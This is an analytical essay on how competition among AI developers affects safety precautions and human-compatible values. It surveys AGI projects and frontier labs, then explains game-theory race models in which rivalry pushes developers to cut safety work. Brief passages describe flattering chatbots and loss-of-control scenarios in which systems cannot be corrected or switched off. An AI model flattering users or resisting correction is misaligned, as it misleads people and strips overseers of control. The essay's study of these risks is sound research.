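# Competition among AI developers and its effect on human-compatible values

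## The developers, the values at issue and the basic concepts

Dozens of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments treat the competition as partly their own. President Trump has told American AI leaders that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. In November 2026 President Putin said that Russia must update its national strategy to gain a leading position, according to a monthly review by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026).

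Besides deciding which developer wins, competition could make AI systems more or less likely to act on values that people can live with. A company in a hurry may skip the work that makes its system trustworthy, or it may do more of that work because customers leave when a system misbehaves. Somebody who fears that a careless developer will win might fund a careful one to speed it up. Whether that is wise depends a good deal on how competition affects AI systems' values, because the careful developer is also one more competitor.

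A developer here is any company, laboratory or state body that trains advanced AI models, and a project is one such effort.

### How the field grew

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group that studies threats to civilisation, made the first serious attempt to count the projects working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. The institute's study, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), found 45 projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, which were based in 23 countries and had some presence in 37. The United States had 32 of them, China five and Britain four, and the rest were in other countries, including Iceland and Pakistan.

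The count rose from 45 to 72 mostly because the second survey used better search methods. Of the 39 projects it added, 26 came from methods the first survey had not used: 14 from Crunchbase (a company database), 11 from GitHub (a code-sharing site) and one from a reader's tip. Using the longer list, Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that at least 70 projects had already existed in 2017. They also reclassified the older projects under the newer rules, so the columns below are roughly comparable.

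| | Found by the 2017 survey | Active in 2017, as recounted in 2020 | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| At private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Stating a goal of benefiting humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Stating an intellectual goal | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| With dedicated safety work | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| With no safety position that the authors could find | 26 | 39 | 38 |

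The real change lies between the second and third columns, and it is small: a few more companies, a few fewer universities.

The rows on goals count only explicit statements, so they reflect what founders chose to write on their websites. Only three projects in 2020 named profit as an aim, though 45 were inside for-profit corporations. On safety, 18 projects had dedicated efforts, 12 acknowledged the problem without working on it and four dismissed it. A stated goal of benefiting humanity was only loosely associated with attention to safety. Of the 20 projects with that as their sole stated goal, 11 at least acknowledged safety issues, and the other nine showed no visible engagement with them. By comparison, four of the 11 projects with purely intellectual goals at least acknowledged the issues.

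The field also looked less competitive in 2020 than it does today. American partners took part in six of the nine projects with any Chinese involvement, and Fitzgerald and colleagues judged the relationship more cooperative than competitive. They found no public sign that any government was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

The list turned out to be a poor guide to which groups would matter later. It left out groups working on deep learning (training large neural networks, the method behind today's leading systems) unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. A careful search found no AGI project at Alibaba. Two of the four largest entries were academic brain-research projects in Lausanne. Anthropic, which split off from OpenAI in 2021, did not yet exist.

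### Who the developers are now

Only a few developers are at the front of the field. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's yearly survey, describes a "three-lab race" between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) names the same three and places xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia around them.

Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. They include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which are known abroad, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Some come from unexpected industries. The food-delivery company Meituan released a model in June 2026 that was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by the end of the month. Observers disagree about how far these developers trail the American leaders and how carefully they work.

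Few of the leading AI developers are European. *Quién es quién en la carrera por el dominio* (2026), a guide to the 13 leading companies in the Spanish newspaper El Periódico, lists six American companies, six Chinese and one from the European Union. France's Mistral is the European developer that comes up repeatedly. Very few of the 50 most used models in OpenRouter's data come from outside the United States and China, according to *SAD i kineske tvrtke obučavaju gotovo sve najkorištenije AI modele na svijetu*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug. The number of Chinese models in the top 50 rose from five in early 2025 to 20 in May 2026.

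Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measures output using a hand-picked database of "notable" models, which it cautions is not a census. For 2025 the database lists 50 models from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea and two from Europe. Companies alone produced 87 of that year's 95 models and universities alone produced one, so academic groups, which made up a fifth of the 2020 survey, have almost disappeared from this part of the field. Chinese and American companies are both releasing models quickly. In September 2026, ten Chinese companies launched 16 models and five American companies launched or updated at least ten, according to a Nikkei count cited by NDTV.

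Three developers are at the frontier, about a dozen are at or near it, and several dozen maintain a respectable family of models. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so far more people can operate a strong system than can build one. But revenue is concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

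### Human-compatible values, and alignment with whom

Human-compatible values are goals and limits in an AI system under which people keep control of their affairs and are not seriously harmed. This standard is deliberately minimal, so quite different systems could meet it, and no one has to settle which moral theory is true. The term describes the system rather than its developer, because a developer with admirable aims can still train a model that pursues something else.

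Alignment, a related term, means the match between what an AI system pursues and what some party wants. The term causes a lot of confusion when writers don't name the party, because users, developers, states and the wider public often want different things from the same system.

Flattery is a mild case. In the short term, a chatbot that agrees with everything may please its user and earn its developer a loyal subscriber, but it is doubtful that the user would want such a chatbot on reflection. Xinhua reports that a French expert committee advised President Macron in November 2026 to restrict such mechanisms because they could harm people's thinking, their mental health and the working of society.

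Crime is a more serious case. The same month, the College Board, which runs the American university entrance exam, confirmed that hackers had broken into one of its systems. Early findings suggest that they used an open-source AI tool called ARTEX. If so, the tool caused harm because it was well aligned with its users. The user can also be a state. Software that identified a government's critics from their private messages would serve the ministry that ordered it, but not the critics.

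Evidence that competition makes models more obedient or more pleasant concerns their alignment with users, and may be weak evidence about human-compatible values. Refusing harmful requests, for example, can lower a model's score on alignment with users while raising its score on human-compatible values.

### Three kinds of danger

People use one name for different worries about AI. In their introduction, Fitzgerald and colleagues distinguish the risk that humanity fails to control a general AI from the risk that whoever does control it uses it in a "power play".

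Loss of control covers accidents, which can happen without anyone intending harm. They range from a system that causes damage while pursuing a badly specified goal to one that people can no longer correct or switch off. With concentrated power, by contrast, the system does exactly what its owners tell it, and those owners, whether a company, a government or a small group, use it to escape the courts, voters and competitors that would otherwise constrain them.

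Misuse differs from both in that anyone with access may be responsible. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in April 2026 that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) adds that some such models may have fewer guardrails than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

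Competition affects these dangers differently. Having ten developers creates ten chances for somebody to lose control and ten sources of tools for criminals, but makes it harder for any one developer to dominate. A single developer could take its time over testing, but could also end up with a dangerous amount of power. A proposal that lowers one risk may therefore raise another, and much of the disagreement about competition comes from disagreement about which danger is worst.

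### Four terms from safety and economics

Safety precautions are the testing, safeguards and delay that lower the chance of disaster but slow a developer down or reduce performance. De-icing an aircraft is similar. It uses fluid and takes time, and on many mornings the flight might have gone well without it. Precautions are tempting to trim because their drawbacks are certain and their benefits are mostly invisible.

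An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not make the decision that caused it. A householder who puts off servicing an old gas boiler saves the whole fee, while the family next door bears part of the risk. A developer that cuts its testing short is in a similar position if most of the harm from a failure would fall on strangers. A monopolist would also tend to take too few precautions, so the problem can exist without competition, though competition can make it worse or better.

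A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The outcome is not necessarily good. When everyone at a concert stands, nobody sees better than if everyone had stayed seated, but anyone who sits down alone sees only backs. The concept explains how developers who would all prefer more testing could all do less of it, and why one developer's decision to test more may not change much.

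A race is a contest in which being first or strongest brings a much larger reward than coming second. Families bidding for the same house are in a race because the first to sign gets the house and the others get nothing, so in a hot market buyers waive the structural survey. Two bakeries on one street also compete, but the second-best bakery still sells bread, so neither gains much by skipping food safety checks to open an hour earlier. One of the main disputes about AI development is whether it is more like the house sale or the bakeries.

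### What "more competition" can mean

The phrase covers at least three separate changes, and studies of one often get quoted as if they settled another.

The simplest measure of competition is the number of rival developers. By that measure, China has more competition than the United States, and a newly funded project adds one more rival wherever it is based.

How close the developers are to each other is separate from how many there are. A twentieth developer that is years behind adds to the count without giving the leader any reason to hurry, while a merger of two followers can reduce the count and produce a stronger challenger. The leading developers are currently close by some measures. ITHome's weekly ranking, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), reports scores from Arena, a site where people vote blind between the answers of different models. In the last week of November 2026, Google's best model scored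 1,527 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 1,488. By the usual formula for such scores, a gap of 39 points means that voters would prefer Google's answer about 56% of the time, though these votes measure taste rather than ability.

Developers compete on several things, including capability and price. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth on that same Arena list, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that it ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests. On price, Xinhua describes a shift from model size towards efficiency and cost, with OpenAI cutting the token prices of its latest model by 20 percent and the average cost per task of Alibaba's newest falling by about 60 percent. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* observes that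 none of the four companies in its title has defined in a filing what "winning" would mean. What developers compete on matters for values because rivalry over price or reliability resembles the example of the bakeries, while rivalry to be first to some decisive capability resembles that of the house.

### The answers people give

Some argue, based on game-theory models of races, that more rivals mean more danger because each has a stronger motive to cut precautions. Others expect competition to improve alignment because users can abandon a system that works against them. A third group would support the best-intentioned project, reasoning that somebody will build these systems anyway and it should be someone careful.

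The remaining answer is for developers to slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in an essay in September 2026. International Business Times Australia reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the essay, and that critics called the agreement a cartel. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released or announced new products by 8 October.

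## Why a race to be first can erode safety precautions

The standard mathematical version of the claim that a race makes developers careless comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI and derives how much safety each would give up to win. The model is short and heavily simplified, but it is worth describing in full because later researchers have mostly challenged it by changing one part at a time.

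### The model

Each of n teams has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses its level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

After that, only the winner's choice matters. With probability s the winning AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues treat precautions as the work of giving an AI human-compatible values, so 1 − s is roughly the chance that the winner's system lacks those values.

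A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The number µ is the size of the range of ability among teams. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ = 1, the least capable team can therefore match the score of the most capable one by taking no precautions while the other takes all of them. If µ = 4, dropping all precautions offsets only a quarter of the range, so cutting corners seldom decides the race.

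In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This can happen because a company can know its exact budget and staff without knowing whether its approach will work. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team shave a sliver, ε, off its precautions. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win is worth s to the team, while a rival's win would have been worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win brings a gain of es. The total gain is ε × es/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The team keeps shaving for as long as the gain is bigger than the loss. The two are equal when

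s = µ/(en),

and if this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

With e = 1 and µ = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 0.2, and the risk is 80%. The gain from cutting safety by ε is ε × es/µ, which doesn't depend on the number of teams, n. But the expected loss shrinks as teams join, because a team's AI can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and each of five teams expects to win only one time in five.

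Each of the five teams has an expected payoff of 0.04 at the equilibrium, but would have 0.2 if they all took full precautions. No team can reach the higher payoff by changing only its own choice.

### When teams know how strong they are

Suppose next that each team knows its own capability, x, and nobody else's. It wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)^(n − 1). Armstrong and colleagues weigh the same gain against the same loss and get

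s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)),

again capped at 1. Weak teams gamble because they would probably lose otherwise, while strong teams can afford to be careful. Any team whose capability is above the threshold K = 1 + e(n − 1) takes full precautions. To get the overall risk, one averages over the possible winners: it is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) when µ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) when µ is above it.

With enmity e = 0.5, the capability threshold K is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five. When the maximum capability µ is 1, every team is below the threshold, and going from two teams to five raises the risk from 55.6% to 72.2%. When µ is 4, the same change lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

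Armstrong and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. At µ = 4, however, a gambler wins more often with five teams than with two, because the best of five falls below its threshold of 3 about 24% of the time, while the better of two falls below 1.5 only 14% of the time. The overall risk is still slightly lower with five teams because the best of five is usually near the top of the gambling range, where precautions are almost complete. When it does gamble, its average chance of disaster is one in six, compared with one in three for the better of two. At µ = 6 the explanation holds, since a gambler wins 3% of the time with five teams and 6% with two. The risks of disaster are then 0.5% and 2.1%, respectively.

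So extra teams can make this race safer, but only when it is already fairly safe. With e = 0.5, the two lines cross at about µ = 3.8. In other models with different assumptions, extra rivals can also reduce recklessness.

Finally, suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Only the gap between the top two, ∆, then matters. The second team can overtake the leader only by choosing precautions more than ∆ below the leader's, which would give it a working AI with probability of at most s − ∆. If it gives up and lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can safely raise its precautions until the second team is indifferent between these, which happens when s − ∆ = (1 − e)s, or

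s = ∆/e.

The leading team takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, from full precautions when the lead is big enough to almost none when a rival is right behind. Adding teams narrows the expected lead, which is µ/(n + 1), so more teams always mean more risk under public information.

The table gives the risk of disaster from the 2013 formulas.

| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 1: two teams | five teams | e = 0.5, µ = 1: two teams | five teams | e = 0.5, µ = 4: two teams | five teams |
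|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 66.7% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 72.2% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Every team's capability | 66.7% | 83.3% | 41.7% | 67.2% | 12.0% | 26.5% |

Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI developers, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The table is mainly useful for seeing whether the risk rises or falls, and how sharply.

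### Enmity and compatible goals

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. In the version without information, the risk depends on enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) only through their product, en, so halving the enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams. For example, five teams at enmity 0.2 are as safe as a single team at enmity 1.

The more hostile teams are to each other, the more each gains by beating its rivals. A team cuts corners on safety to succeed instead of a rival, so if it would be nearly as happy with the rival's success, it has little reason to accept even a small extra chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

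Developers with compatible goals can each lose the race and still live in a world they find acceptable, for example if each expects the other's system to leave people in control of their affairs. But enmity in the model is a developer's own opinion of its rival, which may be right. A developer that expects its rival to use AI to escape all outside control will have a high e, and advice to be more trusting won't (and perhaps shouldn't) change its mind.

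In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) separate two sources of enmity. The first is existing hostility. They presume the American government would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain. The second is how much worse it is to lose than to win. Even bitter enemies are unlikely to cut many corners to build the next fighter jet first, because coming second is only slightly worse. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" describes a contest in which coming second is much worse, and people who believe it have a reason to take more risk even against a rival they don't hate.

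### Does it hurt to know more about rivals?

The 2013 paper's most surprising claim is that information is harmful. In the table, the top row is never worse than the other two. At maximum enmity, making every team's capability public is also at least as dangerous as letting each team know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning knowledge that makes things worse for the people who have it. If this applied generally, developers would do harm by publishing their test results, because that keeps one another informed.

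Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that the second part of the claim depends on how the race picks its winner. In the 2013 model the highest score wins for certain, however small the margin. They replaced this with a formula in which a better score only improves the odds. If two states have net performance k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety, as before), the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

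The number m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that gives up a tenth of all possible precautions gains a lead of 0.1. With that lead, it wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6, and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the formula approaches the 2013 rule.

Information about rivals has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart in capability take fewer risks, because the weaker one can't win and the stronger one doesn't need to hurry. States that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, measured by m. In a simulation with high enmity (0.9), public information was more dangerous than private information only when m was above about 6. In less decisive races it was safer, because a small cut in precautions no longer settled the outcome, so the leader had less reason to make one. An earlier version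 of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dealt specifically with AI and reached the same conclusion.

In the newer model, total ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge. This finding has little practical use, since nobody can keep developers from learning about their own work.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the United States, which had given its own satellite programme a low priority, learned that its rival was slightly ahead. It sped up and launched a satellite within four months. In the missile race, by contrast, Khrushchev boasted about Soviet production without proving it, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and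 the Soviet Union had four.

These cases show that states respond to what they believe about rivals, but are weak evidence for the model. They were picked to fit a two-by-two table, and they mostly concern how fast states built things, with little about which safety measures states dropped. The missile case also fits badly in one respect, because America kept building after 1961, when it knew it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

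A wide gap between competitors may not make all of them more cautious. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A state far behind an enemy it fears may use a risky technology anyway because it has no other option.

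The leading AI developers are close together by some public measures, such as scores in blind votes. This closeness is alarming if the race is decisive, but fairly harmless if a small lead brings only a little extra revenue.

### How far the assumptions hold

In the 2013 model, safety precautions erode largely because there is exactly one winner, however small the margin. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a blog post about the incentives in such races, compares this rule to a cliff. If two players are nearly level, the one behind can go from certain defeat to certain victory by moving a tiny amount of effort from safety to speed. The move is always worthwhile because the victory has a definite value and the added danger is close to zero. The other player then does the same, and precautions shrink step by step. If the outcome is uncertain, the cliff becomes a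 slope, and a small cut in safety only slightly improves the odds of winning.

A commenter on the post, who had summarised it for the Alignment Newsletter, argued that such cliffs mostly don't exist in reality, because nobody knows who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. That seems right about AI products so far, since several developers are selling competing models. The argument is less clearly right for a system that could rapidly improve itself or disable its rivals, which is closer to the scenario in the 2013 paper.

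The pressure remains even without a single winner. Another commenter suggested a game with hundreds of rounds, where in each round a developer gets money and power in proportion to its investment in capabilities. Every release then rewards haste, and the developer needs that reward to pay for the next round.

More than one developer can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model so that the loser's precautions also affect the overall risk, and found that this makes the race more dangerous. Each state's precautions now partly benefit its rival, but still slow that state down just as much. However, when states know only their own capability and enmity is below its maximum, weak states put more into safety, because their precautions matter even if they lose. The biggest risks then come from fairly strong states, which are more likely to win. For two teams with e = 1,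 µ = 1 and no information, where the higher score wins, the risk rises from 50% to 75% if both sides' precautions count equally.

Armstrong and colleagues also simplify the trade-off between safety and speed by assuming that each unit of safety reduces performance by exactly one unit and that everybody knows this. Some trade-off is plausible, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a developer which delays a model for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so developers may keep doing it even in a race.

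Developers in the model also know exactly how dangerous their systems are. Suppose instead that the two teams in the first calculation, with e = 1 and µ = 1, each believe that the chance of disaster is half what it really is. Cutting a given amount of safety would then seem to add only half as much risk, and winning with a risky system would look more attractive. The equilibrium would fall from half precautions to none, and disaster would become certain. Overestimating the danger would help, and a developer may become much more careful if its own work starts to frighten it. But the developer that worries least gets the lead in a race, so the errors don't simply cancel out.

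Developers can have reasons to rush even without rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: discounting, which means valuing benefits less the later they arrive; the risk that a developer imposes on others; and the contest itself. Discounting would still push an impatient developer with no competitors to hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's example of the Manhattan Project, which kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

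### When fear of disaster is enough

There is an obvious reply to all this. A disaster would hurt the developer that caused it, so a developer that is frightened enough should refuse to cut corners whatever its rivals do. The 2013 model already includes this motive, as the loss of ε/n, and it is why the teams there usually keep some precautions. The blog post works out when the motive wins. With two developers, cutting safety to gain speed makes sense only if

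A developer in a race to be first benefits from cutting safety precautions if the relative fall in its chance of building a safe AI, divided by the relative rise in its chance of winning, is less than its relative loss if a rival wins.

The right-hand side measures how much less a developer expects to gain if its rival wins than if it wins itself. It increases with enmity and with the rival's carelessness.

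Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of building a safe system and a 50% chance of winning, and that skipping some tests would lower the first to 76% and raise the second to 55%. Safety falls by a twentieth and the chance of winning rises by a tenth, a ratio of one half. If the rival is equally careful, skipping the tests makes the developer better off by its own standards only when its enmity, or aversion to the rival winning, is greater than this ratio. The developer would therefore be worse off skipping them if enmity is 0.3 and better off if it is 0.8. Against a much more careful rival, the developer may do better to put more effort into safety, even if this makes it more likely to lose.

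So racing isn't always the rational choice, even for a selfish developer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case about states. It argues that people who favour racing are wrong to treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. According to the paper, they overestimate the winner's gains and underestimate the dangers, and a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

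But fear of a disaster stops restraining developers in several situations, some of which look realistic. The clearest is when rivals are highly hostile to each other. If a developer thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, it gains nothing from avoiding a disaster when the rival wins.

Even without enmity, a well-meaning developer that is far behind a reckless rival can have a sound reason to become less careful, up to a point. Suppose a developer only wants somebody to build a safe AI and doesn't care who. Its own system has an 80% chance of being safe but only a 10% chance of winning, and its rival's system has a 20% chance of being safe. The overall chance of a good outcome is 26%. Suppose also that the developer's chance of winning rises at a steady rate as it gives up safety, reaching 50% if it becomes as careless as its rival. It does best by cutting corners until it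 has a 25% chance of winning. Its own system is then safe only 57.5% of the time, but the overall chance of a good outcome rises to 29%. Copying the rival completely would reduce that overall chance to 20%.

Fear of a catastrophe also fails to restrain a developer that thinks its own caution makes no difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case in which the risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff identically, so it drops out of the decision to wait or deploy, however large the disaster would be. This is correct if the danger is the same whatever the player does, but in the 2013 model the winner's precautions determine the risk. I expect most real cases to lie in between, with a developer's restraint mattering more when few others could take its place.

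Much of the harm from a disaster may also fall on outsiders, so a developer that counts only its own losses will give the risk too little weight. But even when the developer bears all the risk itself, that risk must be very high to guarantee caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a two-player game in which only the reckless player can lose its winnings. If players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, mutual recklessness is the only equilibrium when the chance of losing everything is below 51.5%, and mutual safety is the only equilibrium when it is above 92.1%. Between those thresholds, either outcome can be an equilibrium.

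### Rivals who can watch each other

Real developers release model after model and react to what the others do, rather than making one choice and waiting for the result. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two profit-seeking firms that can change their development speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible, and a disaster would end both firms' profits.

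If the hazard is low, all-out racing is the only stable pattern of the two compared. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and the firms can keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels, both patterns are stable. In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up. The difference is tiny, but it makes slowing down a mistake. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, slowing down would lead to lasting safety and a higher payoff.

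So fear can restrain both firms without outside enforcement, provided each expects the other to respond in kind. "Low" hazard here means low compared with the profits from racing, and the firms count only the profits they would lose. A risk too small to slow them down could still be far too big for everyone else. If firms also cared about the harm to society, they would race over a smaller range of hazard levels.

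At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) starts from this exchange and models what happens when a firm can stop for good but its rival finds out only after a delay. If the delay is short enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. If it is very long, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stops gives up its position long before its rival can respond by stopping too.

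Information about rivals therefore has a different effect here than in the 2013 model. In that model, teams learned how strong their rivals were before making a single choice, and knowing that a rival was close gave them a reason to cut corners on safety. When choices continue over time, a developer can also learn whether its rival is slowing down, and without that knowledge it has little reason to slow down itself. Hidden progress likewise makes restraint harder in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before anyone reacts.

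## Whether more competitors make the race more dangerous

The simplest argument that more competitors bring more danger is that each one adds another chance of disaster. This doesn't account for how competitors affect one another. Suppose every project has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, whatever the others do. With five projects, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. With twenty, it is 33.2%.

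This arithmetic holds only if projects fail independently, and AI projects probably don't. Their developers train similar networks on similar data, hire one another's staff and read the same papers, so they may well all make the same mistake. If a single shared flaw accounted for the entire 2%, twenty projects would be no more likely to cause a disaster than one. If a shared flaw accounted for half of it, the chance of a disaster would be 5.9% for five projects and 19.2% for twenty.

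### What one good system can do

More projects also raise the chance that at least one builds a system with human-compatible values. If each independently has a 30% chance of success, five projects have an 83% chance of at least one success. Similar methods reduce this benefit too, because if all five succeed or fail together, the chance is still 30%. So a project that copies the others' methods adds little to either the danger or the chance of success, and one with unusual methods adds more to both.

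One good system is enough only if it can stop the bad ones. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if nobody stops it, and that when there are several projects, the others' systems prevent nine in ten of these disasters. The chance of a disaster is then 0.4% with two projects, 1.0% with five and 3.9% with twenty. In this example, adding a second project lowers the risk, but each further project raises it, and with about ten projects it is back to 2%. In general, n projects are safer than one only if the others can prevent more than about (n − 1)/n of the disasters, which is four in five for five projects and 19 in 20 for twenty.

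Whether good AI systems could protect people from a bad one depends on the kind of disaster. A company can rebuild its computers from backups after a cyberattack, and a good system might fix the same weakness elsewhere before the attacker reaches it. A contagious disease designed by a bad system could do much of its damage before anyone responded. The defending system also needs abilities comparable to the attacker's and permission to use them. If people could control neither of two very powerful systems, they might still decide a conflict between them by backing the better one, but they would have to know which one that was.

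All these figures hold each project's own risk fixed, but developers choose their precautions partly in response to rivals. In the 2013 race model, extra teams usually made everyone less careful, though they could make an already safe race slightly safer. Later models also differ on whether extra teams raise or lower the risk.

### When the least restrained developer sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. In its model, every developer ends up with a working system and competes with it. Each first chooses a number x, which for AI measures how much the system may do on its own. A higher x makes the system stronger, but any system whose x reaches a critical level causes a catastrophe for all the developers. The critical level is the same for everyone, and nobody knows what it is.

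The risk therefore depends only on the least restrained system, and ten systems with the same x are exactly as dangerous as one. If systems share all their flaws in this way, extra rivals can change the risk only by changing how developers behave.

If there is no catastrophe, a developer's chance of winning is its xᵅ divided by the sum of all developers' xᵅ. The exponent α determines how decisive an advantage is. A developer whose x is 10% higher than its only rival's wins 52% of the time at α = 1 and 95% of the time at α = 30.

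A catastrophe is worth −1 to each developer, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and winning is worth π. A developer with π = 0.1 will accept a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of catastrophe in return for a ten-point increase in the chance of winning. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who wrote that it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any chance of ending mankind. That view would correspond to π = 0. Compton later let the project go on when calculations put the danger at slightly less than three in a million.

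A developer that is more restrained than its least restrained rival can loosen up without adding any risk, because the rival has already set the risk. In equilibrium all developers therefore choose the same x, including those that would much prefer everyone to be careful. Whether a given x can last depends on the developer that most wants to win, since it gains most by going further. It will be tempted to go further if

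α(N − 1)π/(N(N + π))

is greater than the percentage fall in the chance of survival when x rises by 1%. N is the number of developers, and π is the most reckless one's value of winning. The formula measures the pressure towards recklessness.

The table shows this pressure for α = 1. The percentages are the resulting risks of catastrophe in Polborn's worked example, where risk is proportional to x.

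| Most reckless developer's π | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 (2.3%) | 0.016 (1.5%) |
| 1 | 0.17 (14.3%) | 0.13 (11.8%) |
| 10 | 0.42 (29.4%) | 0.53 (34.8%) |

In the first row, extra developers lower the pressure. A catastrophe is just as bad for a developer however many others share it, but a small increase in x is less likely to decide the contest when there are four rivals to beat. Extra developers also raise the pressure in another way. Each of five developers expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose if a catastrophe ends the contest. This effect matters more when the prize is larger. By Polborn's formula, a third developer adds to the pressure only if π is above 1, a fourth only if it is above 5, and a fifth only if it is above 11.

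Polborn considers π = 1 extreme because a developer with that value would accept a coin toss between victory and annihilation. But a developer can also have a high π because it dreads losing. In the 2013 model's terms, π equals e/(1 − e), where e is enmity, so π = 1 corresponds to an enmity of only 0.5 and π = 10 to one of 0.91. A third or fourth competitor could well make the race more dangerous, then, if the developers are bitter enemies.

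The kind of developer that enters can matter more than the number. If three developers with π = 0.1 join two others with the same π, the risk falls from 2.3% to 1.5%. If one of the three newcomers has π = 1 instead, the pressure reaches 0.13 and the risk is 11.8%. The other four don't want this much risk, but they match the newcomer's x because holding back would no longer protect them. A careful newcomer can't bring the others' x down in the same way, because the most reckless developer still sets the level.

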